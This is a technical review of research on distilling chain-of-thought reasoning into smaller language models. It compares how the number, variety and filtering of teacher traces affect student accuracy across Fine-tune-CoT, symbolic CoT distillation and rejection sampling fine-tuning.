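In distillation, a correctness filter takes the place of the verifier, and every correct trace can be added to the training set, so extra samples may help even on questions the teacher solves easily. Namgyu Ho, Laura Schmid and Se-Young Yun were the first to test this idea directly, in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (December 2022), using a method they called Fine-tune-CoT.

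### Three steps and one change

The teacher was text-davinci-002, a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave it each question followed by the words "Let's think step by step", let it write up to 128 tokens of reasoning, and prompted it again for a final answer. They left worked examples out of the prompt because including eight would have made each call about eight times as expensive. They then applied the usual correctness filter and supervised fine-tuning.

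The version with several traces, called diverse reasoning, changes only the first step: the teacher generates D traces at T = 0.7 instead of one greedy trace. The team took that temperature from Wang and colleagues' work on self-consistency and tried no other, so the experiment tests the effect of the number of traces but not of temperature.

The main students were three GPT-3 models with 0.3, 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, which the team fine-tuned through OpenAI's paid service. The twelve tasks covered arithmetic word problems, common-sense questions, date calculations and simple symbol puzzles, such as joining the last letters of several words. The team used up to 64 traces per question on two sets of word problems, MultiArith and SVAMP, and up to 8 on seven other tasks. To save money, they used only one on the three tasks with the largest training sets (GSM8K, AQUA and CommonSenseQA).

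### Results for the largest student

The table gives the accuracy of the 6.7-billion-parameter student, in percent. "Answers only" means fine-tuning on the final answers without any reasoning.

| Task (D) | Test questions | Answers only | One greedy trace | D sampled traces | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (64) | 180 | 15.0 | 33.3 | 53.3 | 78.9 |
| SVAMP (64) | 300 | 20.7 | 12.7 | 30.3 | 64.7 |
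| Date Understanding (8) | 111 | 14.4 | 60.4 | 83.8 | 73.9 |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects (8) | 225 | 33.8 | 64.4 | 73.3 | 50.2 |
| Last Letter Concatenation (8) | 150 | 32.7 | 52.7 | 62.0 | 56.0 |
| AddSub (8) | 119 | 25.2 | 21.0 | 31.1 | 79.0 |
| SingleEq (8) | 152 | 24.3 | 20.4 | 24.3 | 82.2 |
| StrategyQA (8) | 687 | 65.2 | 55.0 | 58.2 | 53.6 |
| Coin Flip (8) | 150 | 72.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 92.7 |

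More traces helped on all nine tasks. On SVAMP, a student trained on one trace per question did worse than one trained only on answers, but with 64 traces it did better. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, training on answers alone still gave the best results, by 7 points.

Smaller students gained too. On Date Understanding, eight traces per question raised the smallest student's accuracy from 17.1%, the level of random guessing, to 58.6%, nearly matching a student more than twenty times its size trained on one trace per question.

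On Date Understanding, the largest student answered 93 questions correctly and its teacher answered 82. A student can beat its teacher because the filter removes the teacher's wrong traces and because fine-tuning shows the student hundreds of questions of one type, while the teacher answered without seeing any examples. The teacher might have scored higher with worked examples in its prompt. The researchers cite earlier work in which such examples raised a large model's accuracy on MultiArith from 78.7% to 93.0%.

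The paper's text reports gains of about 26 points on MultiArith and 17 on SVAMP, while the table gives 20.0 and 17.7. The table measures gains from one greedy trace, while the text measures them from one trace sampled at T = 0.7, which gave 28.9% on MultiArith and 13.3% on SVAMP. This explains the SVAMP figure, but it gives a gain of only 24.4 points on MultiArith. The rest probably comes from using the best score, 55.6% at D = 32, instead of the score at D = 64.

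The team also trained open models from the T5, Flan-T5 and GPT-2 families, with 60 to 774 million parameters. Extra traces usually helped these models too, but by less. The largest T5 model rose from 10.6% to 17.8% on MultiArith, while a few scores fell. For these models, the researchers reported the best test score from up to 20 passes over the data and noted that scores varied a lot between passes. Picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result, so small differences between these students mean little.

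### What else grows with D

Ho, Schmid and Yun suggested that the student benefits from the diversity of "reasoning paths and linguistic templates". They did not remove duplicate traces or measure how much the traces for a question differed, and three other things changed along with D.

The first is the amount of text. With 420 training questions, MultiArith yields 26,880 sampled traces at D = 64, of which about 20,000 would pass the filter if the teacher is as accurate when sampling as under greedy decoding. The student with one greedy trace per question trained on 323. The team did not control for this difference by repeating the same few traces until the volume matched, or by comparing similar traces with varied ones at equal volume. A later study of symbolic chain-of-thought distillation separated volume from variety.

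Sampling more traces also adds questions to the training set. The greedy teacher solved 323 of the 420 MultiArith training questions and 448 of the 700 for SVAMP, so the filter removed 23% and 36% of the questions. Repeated sampling recovers many of them. A question the teacher solves 20% of the time has an 83% chance of contributing at least one trace when D = 8, and is almost certain to contribute when D = 64. Part of the gain may come from these recovered questions, which tend to be harder.

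Finally, OpenAI's service chose the training settings according to the size of the dataset. It made four passes over the data, set the batch size (the number of examples behind each weight update) to 0.2% of the training examples, and adjusted the learning rate to the batch size. A set of 20,000 traces therefore gets batches of about 40 and roughly 2,000 updates, compared with about 1,300 updates for 323 traces taken one at a time. The student with 64 traces saw about 60 times as much text in only 1.5 times as many updates, so each update was less noisy. That could improve a student even if all the traces for a question followed the same path.

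### Wrong reasoning behind right answers

On Date Understanding, which has five or six choices per question, 28% of the traces that passed the filter had faulty reasoning. One student answer that the researchers printed as an example of correct output reaches the right choice through a flawed argument. In the question, Jane was born on the last day of February 2000 and turns 16 today, and the student must give the date a month ago. The student put her birthday on 28 February, though 2016 was a leap year, and worked out 28 January. That date was not among the choices, so it picked 29 January, which is correct.

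To see how much such traces matter, the team read all 170 teacher traces that had passed the answer check for this task and rejected 47 for faulty or misleading steps. They then trained students on all 170, on the 123 sound traces, and on a random 123 of the 170.

| Training set | Traces | 0.3B student | 1.3B student | 6.7B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All that passed the answer check | 170 | 17.1 | 38.7 | 60.4 |
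| Hand-picked for sound reasoning | 123 | 17.1 | 28.8 | 55.0 |
| Random subset | 123 | 17.1 | 18.9 | 50.5 |

The hand-picked set gave better results at equal size, but the full set, including its flawed traces, beat it by 5.4 points for the largest student and 9.9 for the middle one. The researchers concluded that traces with wrong reasoning can still help a student, and that filtering involves a trade-off between quality and quantity. The smallest student learned nothing from any of the sets, and the differences for the other two amount to 5 to 11 test questions.

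The design also uses only one trace per question, so rejecting 47 traces removes 47 questions. The flawed traces may have helped only because the student saw more questions. At D = 8, a question that lost one bad trace would often keep several good ones, so strict filtering would do much less harm. The experiments did not test this. Later pipelines do combine multiple traces with strict filtering. In *Learning from Diverse Reasoning Paths with Routing and Collaboration* (2025), for example, a judge model removes traces with spurious steps after the answer check.

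The same trade-off appears in recent models. *Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li et al., 2026) trained a reasoning model to think more briefly, using either 1,000 traces or only the 421 with correct answers. The full set gave 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on HMMT 2025, another mathematics contest, while the filtered set gave 43.3% and 33.3%. Fan and colleagues attribute the gap to the loss of long, exploratory traces in filtering. They did not train on a random 421 traces, so the smaller set size could explain the gap just as well. Before this training, the model scored 73.3% on AIME 2025, higher than either trained version.

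*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) did match the number of right-answer and wrong-answer traces, sampling 64 solutions per problem at T = 0.8 and keeping one of each. On Countdown, where a solver combines given numbers to reach a target, three students that started near zero reached 16 to 21% after training on the wrong-answer traces and 34 to 38% after training on the right-answer ones. Right-answer traces therefore helped about twice as much as wrong-answer ones. This fits the hand-picked result on Date Understanding better than the idea that errors are harmless.

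All of these experiments score the student's final answers, which can hide damage to its reasoning. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, distilled an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical exam questions, with two traces per question at T = 0.7 and a check on the final answer. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3%, but the share of reasoning steps that a judge model flagged as factually wrong rose from 30.6% to 50.3%. Two clinicians who rated 450 steps without knowing their source also found an increase, of about 13 points. On questions the student answered correctly both before and after training, the error rate still rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. The teacher's traces had an error rate of 17.3%, so the student did not simply inherit the teacher's mistakes.

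*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) paired deliberately incorrect traces with correct answers. Students trained on these traces gave the best final answers, while students trained on correct traces did better on the intermediate steps. Whether flawed traces help therefore depends on whether people will read the student's reasoning or use only its answer.

### Extra traces against new questions

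Ho, Schmid and Yun also estimated what their data cost. They assumed that a person paid $20 an hour could write 30 question-and-answer pairs an hour, which comes to $0.67 per pair. A teacher trace cost about half a cent at OpenAI's prices, so one new question cost as much as roughly 130 traces. They trained the largest student on every combination of four dataset sizes and seven values of D. The table shows its accuracy on MultiArith.

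| Training questions | D = 1 | D = 2 | D = 4 | D = 8 | D = 16 | D = 32 | D = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 420 | 28.9 | 28.3 | 34.4 | 46.1 | 41.7 | 55.6 | 53.3 |
| 128 | 11.1 | 13.3 | 23.3 | 27.8 | 32.8 | 28.9 | 30.6 |
| 32 | 6.1 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 14.4 | 18.3 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 6.1 | 5.0 | 7.8 |

Going from 128 to 420 questions with one trace each cost $196 and added 17.8 points, while going from one to 64 traces on the 420 questions cost $132 and added 24.4. A student trained on 128 questions with 16 traces each, at $96, scored slightly higher than one trained on 420 questions with a single trace each, at $282. The difference was larger on SVAMP, where 572 more questions cost $384 and added 2.6 points, while 63 more traces per question cost $221 and added 17.0.

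When the number of teacher traces stays roughly fixed, new questions help more than extra traces, as the variance argument predicts. On MultiArith, a student trained on 420 questions with one trace each reached 28.9%. With 512 traces, the student reached 23.3% if they covered 128 questions, 18.3% if they covered 32 and 7.8% if they covered eight. Extra traces are still the better choice here because they are much easier to get than new questions. Yu and colleagues found almost no difference between such splits, but their smallest set had 500 questions, more than the largest one here.

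The individual cells are noisy. Each score has a standard error of up to 3.7 points, and doubling D from 8 to 16 on the full training set led to eight fewer correct answers. Accuracy clearly rises from left to right, but it is unclear where it levels off.

The price ratio is also specific to short traces and easy questions. In 2022, half a cent bought about 250 tokens. Fan and colleagues found that a Qwen3 reasoning model with 4 billion parameters used about 21,000 tokens per AIME 2025 problem on average, which would have cost 42 cents at the 2022 price. Token prices have fallen since then, and people who can write and check contest problems charge far more than 67 cents a question. The estimate also leaves out the cost of training the student on the extra text.

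### Templates, missing tasks and old models

Many of the datasets contain groups of questions that share a template and differ only in names and numbers. The team split most of the datasets at random, so some test questions had near-copies in the training set. When they kept all questions from a template in the same set, the largest student's accuracy fell from 34.4% to 21.4% on MultiArith and from 60.4% to 49.1% on Date Understanding, still well above guessing. The random-split scores in this comparison are those of students trained on one trace per question, so the test apparently did not cover diverse reasoning. Sixty-four worked solutions to a template could help a student memorise it, so the 20-point gain on MultiArith may shrink on new templates.

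The researchers describe only GSM8K, CommonSenseQA and StrategyQA as free of templates. They left GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, among other tasks, out of the experiment with several traces per question. Using several traces raised accuracy on StrategyQA by 3.2 points, the smallest gain apart from the one on Coin Flip, where the student was already near 100%. But StrategyQA is a poor test because the teacher scored only 53.6% on its yes-or-no questions.

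The omission of GSM8K also matters because its problems take more steps than those in MultiArith, which leaves more room for different reasoning paths. The largest student solved 6.8% of them with one trace per question, and when the researchers read its correct solutions, they found that most were right by chance. Eight traces for each of the 7,473 training questions would have cost roughly $300 at half a cent each, while the whole project spent $1,981 on OpenAI's services.

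The student models date from 2022, and before fine-tuning, the largest solved 5.0% of MultiArith when prompted to reason step by step. In the solutions the researchers read, training on diverse reasoning mainly reduced misreadings of the question. For example, one SVAMP problem asks how many more wrappers than bottle caps Danny found at the park, but also mentions how many he now has at home. A student trained on one trace per question subtracted the wrong pair of numbers. Arithmetic errors remained common even in students trained on many traces per question.

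Current small models rarely need to learn how to read a school word problem. Fan and colleagues measured 97.8% accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MATH500, a set of much harder competition problems, before training it further. Kajitsuka and colleagues found that training such a student on a teacher's traces often lowers its accuracy on competition mathematics, so the large gains from 64 traces in 2022 are weak evidence of what the same method would do now.

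## Symbolic chain-of-thought distillation: volume against variety

Extra traces per question gave the Fine-tune-CoT students more text, more questions and possibly more reasoning paths at the same time. Six months later, in *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, Li, Hessel and colleagues (2023) tried to separate volume from variety by fixing the number of traces and changing only how they picked them. "Symbolic" means that the student learns from the teacher's written text instead of its token probabilities.

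### Thirty short traces per question

The teacher was code-davinci-002, a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The researchers wrote out the reasoning for about ten questions per task, put these examples in the prompt, and sampled 30 traces for every training question at T = 1.0. The students were three of Meta's OPT models, with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Extra traces helped all three, and the scores below are for the largest.

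All three tasks are multiple-choice. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge with five options per question, and OpenBookQA tests elementary science with four. QuaRel has two options and asks how one quantity affects another, for example whether a toy car that rolls further on wood than on carpet meets more resistance on the carpet.

These questions leave little room for different reasoning paths. When asked what magnets may be attracted to, for example, the teacher wrote two sentences, one about metal objects and one about roofing nails, and picked the nails. It also scored higher without reasoning (82.1% on CommonsenseQA, 83.4% on OpenBookQA and 86.9% on QuaRel) than with a greedily decoded reasoning trace (77.6%, 71.8% and 83.3%).

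Li and colleagues trained students with and without known answers. When the answers were known, they discarded traces that reached a wrong answer. This removed 40.4% of the traces for CommonsenseQA, 45.0% for OpenBookQA and 34.2% for QuaRel, leaving an average of 16 to 20 of the 30 traces per question. When the answers were not known, the student trained on all 30, including the wrong ones.

Filtering made the training set smaller and probably less varied, yet the students trained on it were much more accurate. It raised the accuracy of a student's single greedy answer from 60.2% to 67.0% on CommonsenseQA, from 44.4% to 65.8% on OpenBookQA and from 73.4% to 83.8% on QuaRel. Yu and colleagues found wrong-answer traces nearly as useful as right-answer ones in mathematics, but a student can probably learn little from a two-sentence trace that ends in the wrong option.

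### From one trace to fifty

The table shows accuracy in percent after training on unfiltered traces. In the "vote" rows, the student used self-consistency, sampling 30 traces per test question at T = 0.7 and giving the most common answer.

| Task | Student's answer | 1 trace | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | greedy | 53.0 | 58.3 | 59.1 | 60.0 | 60.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | vote | 53.4 | 63.0 | 62.4 | 64.1 | 64.7 |
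| OpenBookQA | greedy | 39.0 | 40.2 | 40.6 | 43.2 | 44.4 |
| OpenBookQA | vote | 38.0 | 37.6 | 51.8 | 59.8 | 57.8 |
| QuaRel | greedy | 62.2 | 68.7 | 69.8 | 70.9 | 73.4 |
| QuaRel | vote | 62.6 | 66.2 | 70.1 | 71.2 | 73.0 |

Going from one trace to 30 added 7.2 points on CommonsenseQA, 5.4 on OpenBookQA and 11.2 on QuaRel when the student gave one greedy answer. On CommonsenseQA, the first four extra traces brought most of the gain. Li and colleagues also sampled 50 traces per question for the filtered condition and found that accuracy plateaued, with 67.2% against 67.0% on CommonsenseQA, 84.9% against 83.8% on QuaRel, and 67.0% for both on OpenBookQA.

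The gains look large partly because a single trace sampled at T = 1.0 is a weak baseline. Students trained on one unfiltered greedy trace per question scored 64.6%, 48.8% and 64.7% with voting, beating the one-sample students on all three tasks and by about 11 points on the first two. The teacher is right more often under greedy decoding, so the first few extra samples may mostly make up for errors that the high temperature introduced. On CommonsenseQA, 30 samples (64.7%) only matched one greedy trace.

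With known answers, the comparison came out as follows.

| Training data | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 63.0 | 60.2 | 59.0 |
| One greedy trace per question | 68.2 | 50.0 | 71.2 |
| 30 samples per question, filtered | 67.0 | 67.0 | 83.8 |

The student trained on the greedy trace scores 1.2 points higher on CommonsenseQA, which could easily be chance. The reported scores are consistent with the sizes of the datasets' development sets, which contain 1,221 questions for CommonsenseQA and 500 for OpenBookQA, according to *Learning Contextualized Knowledge Structures for Commonsense Reasoning* (2020), and 278 for QuaRel, according to *QuaRel* (Tafjord, Clark and colleagues, 2018). If the scores come from these sets, the greedy student answered 15 more CommonsenseQA questions correctly, and each CommonsenseQA score has a standard error of about 1.3 points.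 Li and colleagues also give two scores for the filtered OpenBookQA student, 67.0% and 65.8%, which are also 1.2 points apart.

The gains on the other two tasks, 85 more correct answers on OpenBookQA and 35 on QuaRel, are too large to be due to chance. CommonsenseQA has the most training questions (9,741, against 4,957 for OpenBookQA and 1,941 for QuaRel), so extra traces may have helped less there, but three datasets are too few to establish this.

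Li and colleagues also found that a CommonsenseQA student trained on many traces per question for only 40% of the questions, about 3,900, beat one trained on just the answers to all of them. They suggest that more explanations from the teacher may help more than more labels. However, one greedy trace per question was enough to beat the answers-only student by 5.2 points, so this result is better evidence that training on traces beats training on answers alone than that many traces per question beat one.

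### When a vote helps the student

Voting raised the scores of students trained on many unfiltered traces by 4.5 points on CommonsenseQA and 13.4 on OpenBookQA. It did not help students trained on a single trace per question or on filtered traces. With filtered traces, scores changed by −0.2 points on CommonsenseQA, −2.2 on OpenBookQA and 0.0 on QuaRel.

The fine-tuning loss may explain this. Suppose the teacher picks the right option for an OpenBookQA question in 55% of its samples and each of the three wrong options in 15%. A student trained on 30 unfiltered traces learns something close to that split, so a single sampled answer is often wrong but the most common answer is right. A student trained on only one trace for the question doesn't see the split. After filtering, all the traces for a question end in the same answer, so the student's samples probably agree more often and voting corrects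 fewer errors.

Voting improved the teacher in a similar pattern, by 3.7 points on CommonsenseQA, 14.6 on OpenBookQA and 2.7 on QuaRel. The unfiltered student lost 0.4 points on QuaRel. Voting may have helped least on QuaRel because its questions have only two options, so all wrong votes go to the same answer.

Extra traces also appear more valuable when the student's answers are put to a vote. Between five and 20 traces per question, the OpenBookQA student gained 3.0 points with greedy answers and 22.2 with voting. Voting did not replace the filter, however. Students trained on filtered traces did better with one answer than students trained on unfiltered traces did with 30, by 2.3 points on CommonsenseQA, 8.0 on OpenBookQA and 10.8 on QuaRel.

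### Five traces per question, chosen four ways

To test whether volume or some property of the traces produced these gains, Li and colleagues cut down the set of correct traces in four ways, each leaving an average of five per question.

The first rule picked five of each question's 30 traces at random, to test whether any traces will do. The second, for variety, grouped the embeddings of a question's traces into five clusters and drew one trace from each. The third kept the five traces with the highest average log-probability per token under the teacher. The last kept an average of five traces per question. It ranked questions by the number of different word pairs in their 30 traces, as a sign of how open-ended they were, and kept nine traces per question in the top fifth, then seven, five, three and one in each lower fifth.

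They then trained the same student on each set. Traces chosen at random worked nearly as well as traces chosen by cluster, though there was some evidence in favour of variety. No set of five came close to the full set of correct traces, and the researchers concluded that the volume of traces is a key driver of the improvement. They published these scores only as a chart, so it is hard to judge how large the advantage for variety is relative to the noise.

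The full set was also the most varied. If 5% of a question's correct traces follow a rare path, a random sample of five includes it 23% of the time, and a full set of 18 includes it 60% of the time. The full set's lead over the subsets therefore can't be attributed to volume alone. Only the comparison among the four subsets holds volume fixed.

That comparison offers little contrast, because five random samples at T = 1.0 are already varied. If 20% of the correct traces follow a given path, five random traces include it 67% of the time, so selecting by cluster adds little. None of the four rules aimed for a set of similar traces, although the likelihood rule may have come close to producing one. *MCC-KD* (2023) deliberately varied how similar the traces were while keeping two per question. A 13-billion-parameter student improved on two sets of arithmetic word problems as the traces overlapped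 less.

In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) compared a varied set of traces with a uniform set of equal size. They used rules to label each step of a trace, for example as computation, verification or backtracking, and measured variety by comparing the patterns of labels. They selected both sets from one pool written by a single Qwen3 model, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter student on each, and then applied the same reinforcement learning. The varied set led by 3.39 to 6.17 points of mean Pass@8 on ten mathematics benchmarks. On three public collections, it beat the uniform set by 4.9 to 18.5 points in average mathematics accuracy. Its lead over random choice and four other selection rules was smaller, at 1.2 to 10.8% in relative terms, which fits the idea that a random draw is already fairly varied. Because the method selects from the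 whole pool rather than question by question, the two sets may also contain different questions.

### Weak measures and uniform pools

Li and colleagues clustered traces by embeddings of the whole trace, which are a rough guide to reasoning paths. In *Reasoning Path Divergence*, Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025) compared methods of picking the two most different solutions to each of 100 mathematics problems, using a judge model to check whether the two solutions used different strategies. The strategies differed in 27% of pairs picked at random, 40% of pairs picked with whole-text embeddings, and 53% of pairs picked with the paper's own method, which compares summaries of the steps. Those solutions were long, and embeddings may do better on two-sentence traces.

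Clustering also has drawbacks on multiple-choice tasks. It always returns five groups, even when all the traces follow one path. Like deduplication, it can also give extra weight to flawed traces that passed the filter by luck, as a pure guess does half the time on QuaRel.

There is often little variety to select from. Ju and colleagues used a public collection with 16 solutions per problem and judged that, for 58% of the problems they kept, all the solutions followed essentially one strategy. *Towards Efficient CoT Distillation* (2025), which describes a later trace selector, reports that teachers often write similar traces even at different temperatures. The 58% figure depends on how different two solutions must be for the judge to count them as separate strategies, and it is hard to reconcile with the 53% of problems in which Ju and colleagues' method found two different strategies.

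Their training experiment separated the choice of questions from the choice of traces. They trained each student, starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, on 100 questions with three traces per question, then scored it on the 134 hardest MATH500 problems.

| Questions | Traces | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 49.07 | 77.24 |
| Random | Varied | 50.93 | 77.43 |
| Varied solutions available | Random | 49.81 | 78.36 |
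| Varied solutions available | Varied | 52.61 | 79.29 |

When the questions were chosen at random, choosing varied traces added 0.19 points at Pass@16, or one more solved problem over four runs of the test. This agrees with the near-tie that Li and colleagues found. Choosing questions whose solutions differ added more, and doing both added 2.05 points, or about 11 problems over the four runs.

Ju and colleagues also controlled for the length of training. In the test by Li and colleagues, the full set was more than three times the size of the subsets, so it also brought more than three times as many weight updates if every student made the same number of passes over its data. Ju and colleagues kept the number of updates equal by training one student once on 3,600 different traces (all 16 traces for each of 225 questions) and another twelve times on 300 traces (three random traces for each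 of 100 questions). The student trained on the larger set reached 77.80% at Pass@16, only 0.56 points above the other. Ju's model already solved 75.00% before training, whereas OPT began at or below the level of guessing, so volume may have mattered more for OPT.

Li and colleagues scored one answer per question, either greedy or voted, but the effect of variety may be clearer in Pass@K. Zhang and colleagues sampled two students eight times on each of 64 mathematics questions, between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The student trained on varied traces had slightly lower average accuracy but gave both right and wrong answers on 35 questions, compared with 30 for the student trained on uniform traces. The researchers attribute the later gains to this difference, because in this kind of reinforcement learning students learn only from questions with mixed results.

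## Rejection sampling fine-tuning: counting distinct correct paths

Li and colleagues judged variety by how similar the traces' embeddings were. Two months later, in August 2023, Yuan and colleagues instead counted the distinct lists of equations among correct solutions to GSM8K problems. Their method, rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT), draws many samples and rejects those that fail a check. Each model generates its own extra training data, so RFT needs no separate teacher.

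### What counts as one path

The starting models were Meta's LLaMA and LLaMA2, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model first went through ordinary SFT on the 7,473 GSM8K training questions and their human-written solutions, then generated k traces per question at T = 0.7. The method discarded traces with a wrong final answer or calculation and kept one trace for each distinct list of equations. When several traces shared a list, it favoured the one whose wording differed most from the other kept traces. Finally, the original pre-trained model was fine-tuned on the human solutions plus the kept traces.

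In one training question, Weng earns $12 an hour for babysitting and works for 50 minutes. Suppose one trace calculates her pay per minute as 12/60 = 0.2 dollars and her total as 50 × 0.2 = 10 dollars. Another trace starts with the fact that an hour has 60 minutes, then uses the same two equations. These traces count as one path because their equations match, even though their wording differs. A trace that uses 50/60 = 0.8333 of an hour and then 12 × 0.8333 = 10 counts as a second path because its equations are different.

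Yuan and colleagues print five paths for this question, but the paths use only two or three different methods, so the count overstates the variety.

In another printed example, two of the three paths contain errors but still reach the right answer. A German class has 8 students, 8 more show interest, a fourth of the newcomers drop out and 2 more people leave, which leaves 12. In one flawed path, 4 people drop out instead of 2 and the later departures are missing, so the two mistakes cancel. In the other, the class shrinks to 10, and a later step adds those 10 students a second time, which happens to give the right total. Both paths stay in the training set as distinct paths.

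### A hundred samples, five paths

The table shows LLaMA-7B's results as k increased. Accuracy is the percentage of GSM8K test questions the model answered correctly with greedy decoding.

| Samples per question (k) | Training examples | Distinct paths per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (SFT only) | 7,400 | – | 35.9 |
| 1 | 12,000 | 1.17 | 37.6 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 1.44 | 39.0 |
| 6 | 18,000 | 1.74 | 39.5 |
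| 12 | 22,000 | 2.20 | 41.6 |
| 25 | 28,000 | 2.93 | 40.9 |
| 50 | 35,000 | 3.94 | 40.7 |
| 100 | 47,000 | 5.25 | 41.7 |

One sample can't yield more than one path, so the count of 1.17 presumably includes the human solution. A hundred times as many samples gave only 4.5 times as many paths, and each doubling of k beyond 12 increased the number of paths by about a third.

LLaMA-7B's accuracy stayed at about 41% between k = 12 and k = 100, although the number of paths more than doubled. LLaMA2-7B and the two 13-billion-parameter models gained 1.1 to 2.2 points over the same range. The test set has about 1,320 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

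Adding new questions helped more than adding new paths. Training on all of the GSM8K training questions instead of half raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 30.9% to 35.9%, nearly as much as adding a hundred samples for every question. Nvidia's AceReason-Nemotron 1.1 later examined this trade-off between more questions and more answers per question.

Yuan and colleagues also trained on all the correct traces without removing duplicates. This made the training set more than eight times as large, at about 400,000 examples, but added no distinct paths. The next table includes the results.

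| Model | SFT only | Own samples, one per path | Own samples, duplicates kept | Samples pooled from four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.9 | 41.7 | 43.6 | 49.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 41.6 | 47.5 | 46.7 | 50.3 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.0 | 49.1 | 46.9 | 52.1 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 50.0 | 54.8 | 53.7 | 55.4 |
| LLaMA-33B | 54.6 | 54.5 | – | 56.5 |

Keeping duplicates raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy by 1.9 points and lowered that of the other three models by 0.8 to 2.2 points. Most of these differences are within the noise. The researchers concluded that the number of distinct paths predicts accuracy better than the number of traces, and that removing duplicates greatly reduces training time.

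One of their controls weakens the first conclusion. They trained LLaMA-7B on random fractions of what appears to be the 400,000-example set. An eighth of it, about 50,000 examples, gave 41.1%, against 41.7% for the 47,000 examples without duplicates. The random eighth has about as many correct traces per question as k = 12 produces, so it should contain about 2.2 distinct paths per question instead of 5.25. So with similar amounts of data, having more than twice as many distinct paths made almost no difference. This agrees with the near-tie Li and colleagues found between random and varied traces, although the control covers only one model.

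### Pooling samples from several models

Yuan and colleagues suspected that a single model's samples follow similar logic no matter how many it generates, so they pooled 100 samples per question from each of the four smaller models. Removing duplicates from the pool left 12.84 distinct paths per question. A single model would have produced about nine from 400 samples if its number of distinct paths had kept growing by a third with each doubling of samples.

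LLaMA-7B reached 49.3% when trained on the pooled data, 7.6 points more than when trained on its own samples. The amount of data doesn't explain this gain, because training on a random 100,000 of the model's own traces, close to the pool's 104,000 examples, gave only 41.2%.

The gain from pooling might come from better teachers, since three of the four models in the pool were stronger than LLaMA-7B. LLaMA2-13B, the strongest of the four, gained only 0.6 points from the pool, although its paths per question rose from 5.29 to 12.84. Yuan and colleagues did find that stronger models gain less from extra data, which could also explain LLaMA2-13B's small gain. Training LLaMA-7B on 400 samples per question from LLaMA2-13B alone would help to separate the effect of better teachers from that of more distinct paths, but they didn't run that test.

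### The 33B model: many correct traces, few paths

The conflict between correctness and diversity is clearest in LLaMA-33B. At T = 0.7, an average of 88.7 of its 100 samples per question were correct, compared with 53.3 for LLaMA-7B, but they contained only 2.78 distinct paths. Raising the temperature to 1.0 reduced the number of correct samples by 7%, to 82.4, and increased the number of distinct paths by 72%, to 4.77.

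The researchers attribute this to overfitting, meaning the model had largely memorised the human solutions during the first round of training. Their figures support this explanation. The model got 88.7% of its attempts at training questions right but solved only 54.6% of the test questions, a gap of 34 points. For the four smaller models, the gap was 17 to 22 points.

The 33B model gained nothing from training on its own samples, scoring 54.6% before and 54.5% after. Copies of a memorised solution add little to a training set that already contains the original. Training on samples pooled from the four smaller models raised the 33B model's score to 56.5%, and adding its own samples to that pool raised it to 57.9%. All four smaller models scored lower on the test, so better teachers can't explain the first gain, which makes it the paper's best evidence that variety itself helps. That gain is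 still modest, at about 25 questions. The second came from adding only 0.81 paths per question, which suggests that chance can move the score by a point or so.

LLaMA 65B and LLaMA2 70B gained nothing from the smaller models' pool. Yuan and colleagues report no score for a 33B model trained on its T = 1.0 traces, and they did not search for a better temperature because sampling from that model took too much computation. It is therefore unclear whether temperature alone could have replaced the pool.

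### Do the students learn the extra paths?

To test whether the students' own solutions also became more varied, the researchers sampled 100 traces per test question at T = 0.7 from the trained 7B and 13B models and counted the distinct equation lists among the correct traces. Models trained only on human solutions rarely produced more than eight for a question, and more often produced just one. Models trained on the pool produced more than ten for more questions than models trained on human solutions or models trained on their own samples.

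The students had therefore picked up some of the variety in their training data. Part of the increase may come from their higher accuracy, since a model with more correct traces has more chances to include a new path. Part may also come from reordered sums, which the rule counts as new paths.

GSM8K is no longer a hard test. Yuan and colleagues listed GPT-4 at 92.0% in 2023, and *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) classes the benchmark as saturated. That study also found invalid GSM8K questions that an earlier clean-up had missed. Gains for models that start near 36% show how weak models learn short arithmetic, but may not carry over to models that already solve nearly all of these problems.

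### Training on the rejected traces

RFT discards every trace with a wrong answer. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (Deng, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrajFusion, a method that uses some of them for training. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model generated 16 traces per question at T = 0.7. Each training example contained one or more wrong traces, each followed by a stock phrase that signals a mistake, and ended with a correct trace.

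The number of wrong traces depends on the teacher's error rate for the question multiplied by the number of different wrong answers it gave, up to a cap. If the teacher fails on eight of sixteen attempts and always gives the same wrong answer, the product is 0.5. If it gives four different wrong answers across those eight failures, the product is 2. A question with no failures gets an ordinary RFT example.

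The comparison method used the same questions and correct traces but left out the errors. With 15,000 training examples, TrajFusion raised LLaMA3-8B's average over six mathematics benchmarks from 27.9% to 34.0%. With 100,000 examples, the average gain shrank to about 2.5 points, with a gain of 2.9 on MATH but only 0.4 on GSM8K, whose short solutions allow fewer different mistakes.

Students also scored higher when the errors were more varied. With an average of 1.13 wrong traces per example, they scored 43.2% on MATH when the wrong traces had different answers and 40.7% when the traces had the most common wrong answer. On GSM8K, the scores were 74.0% and 72.3%.

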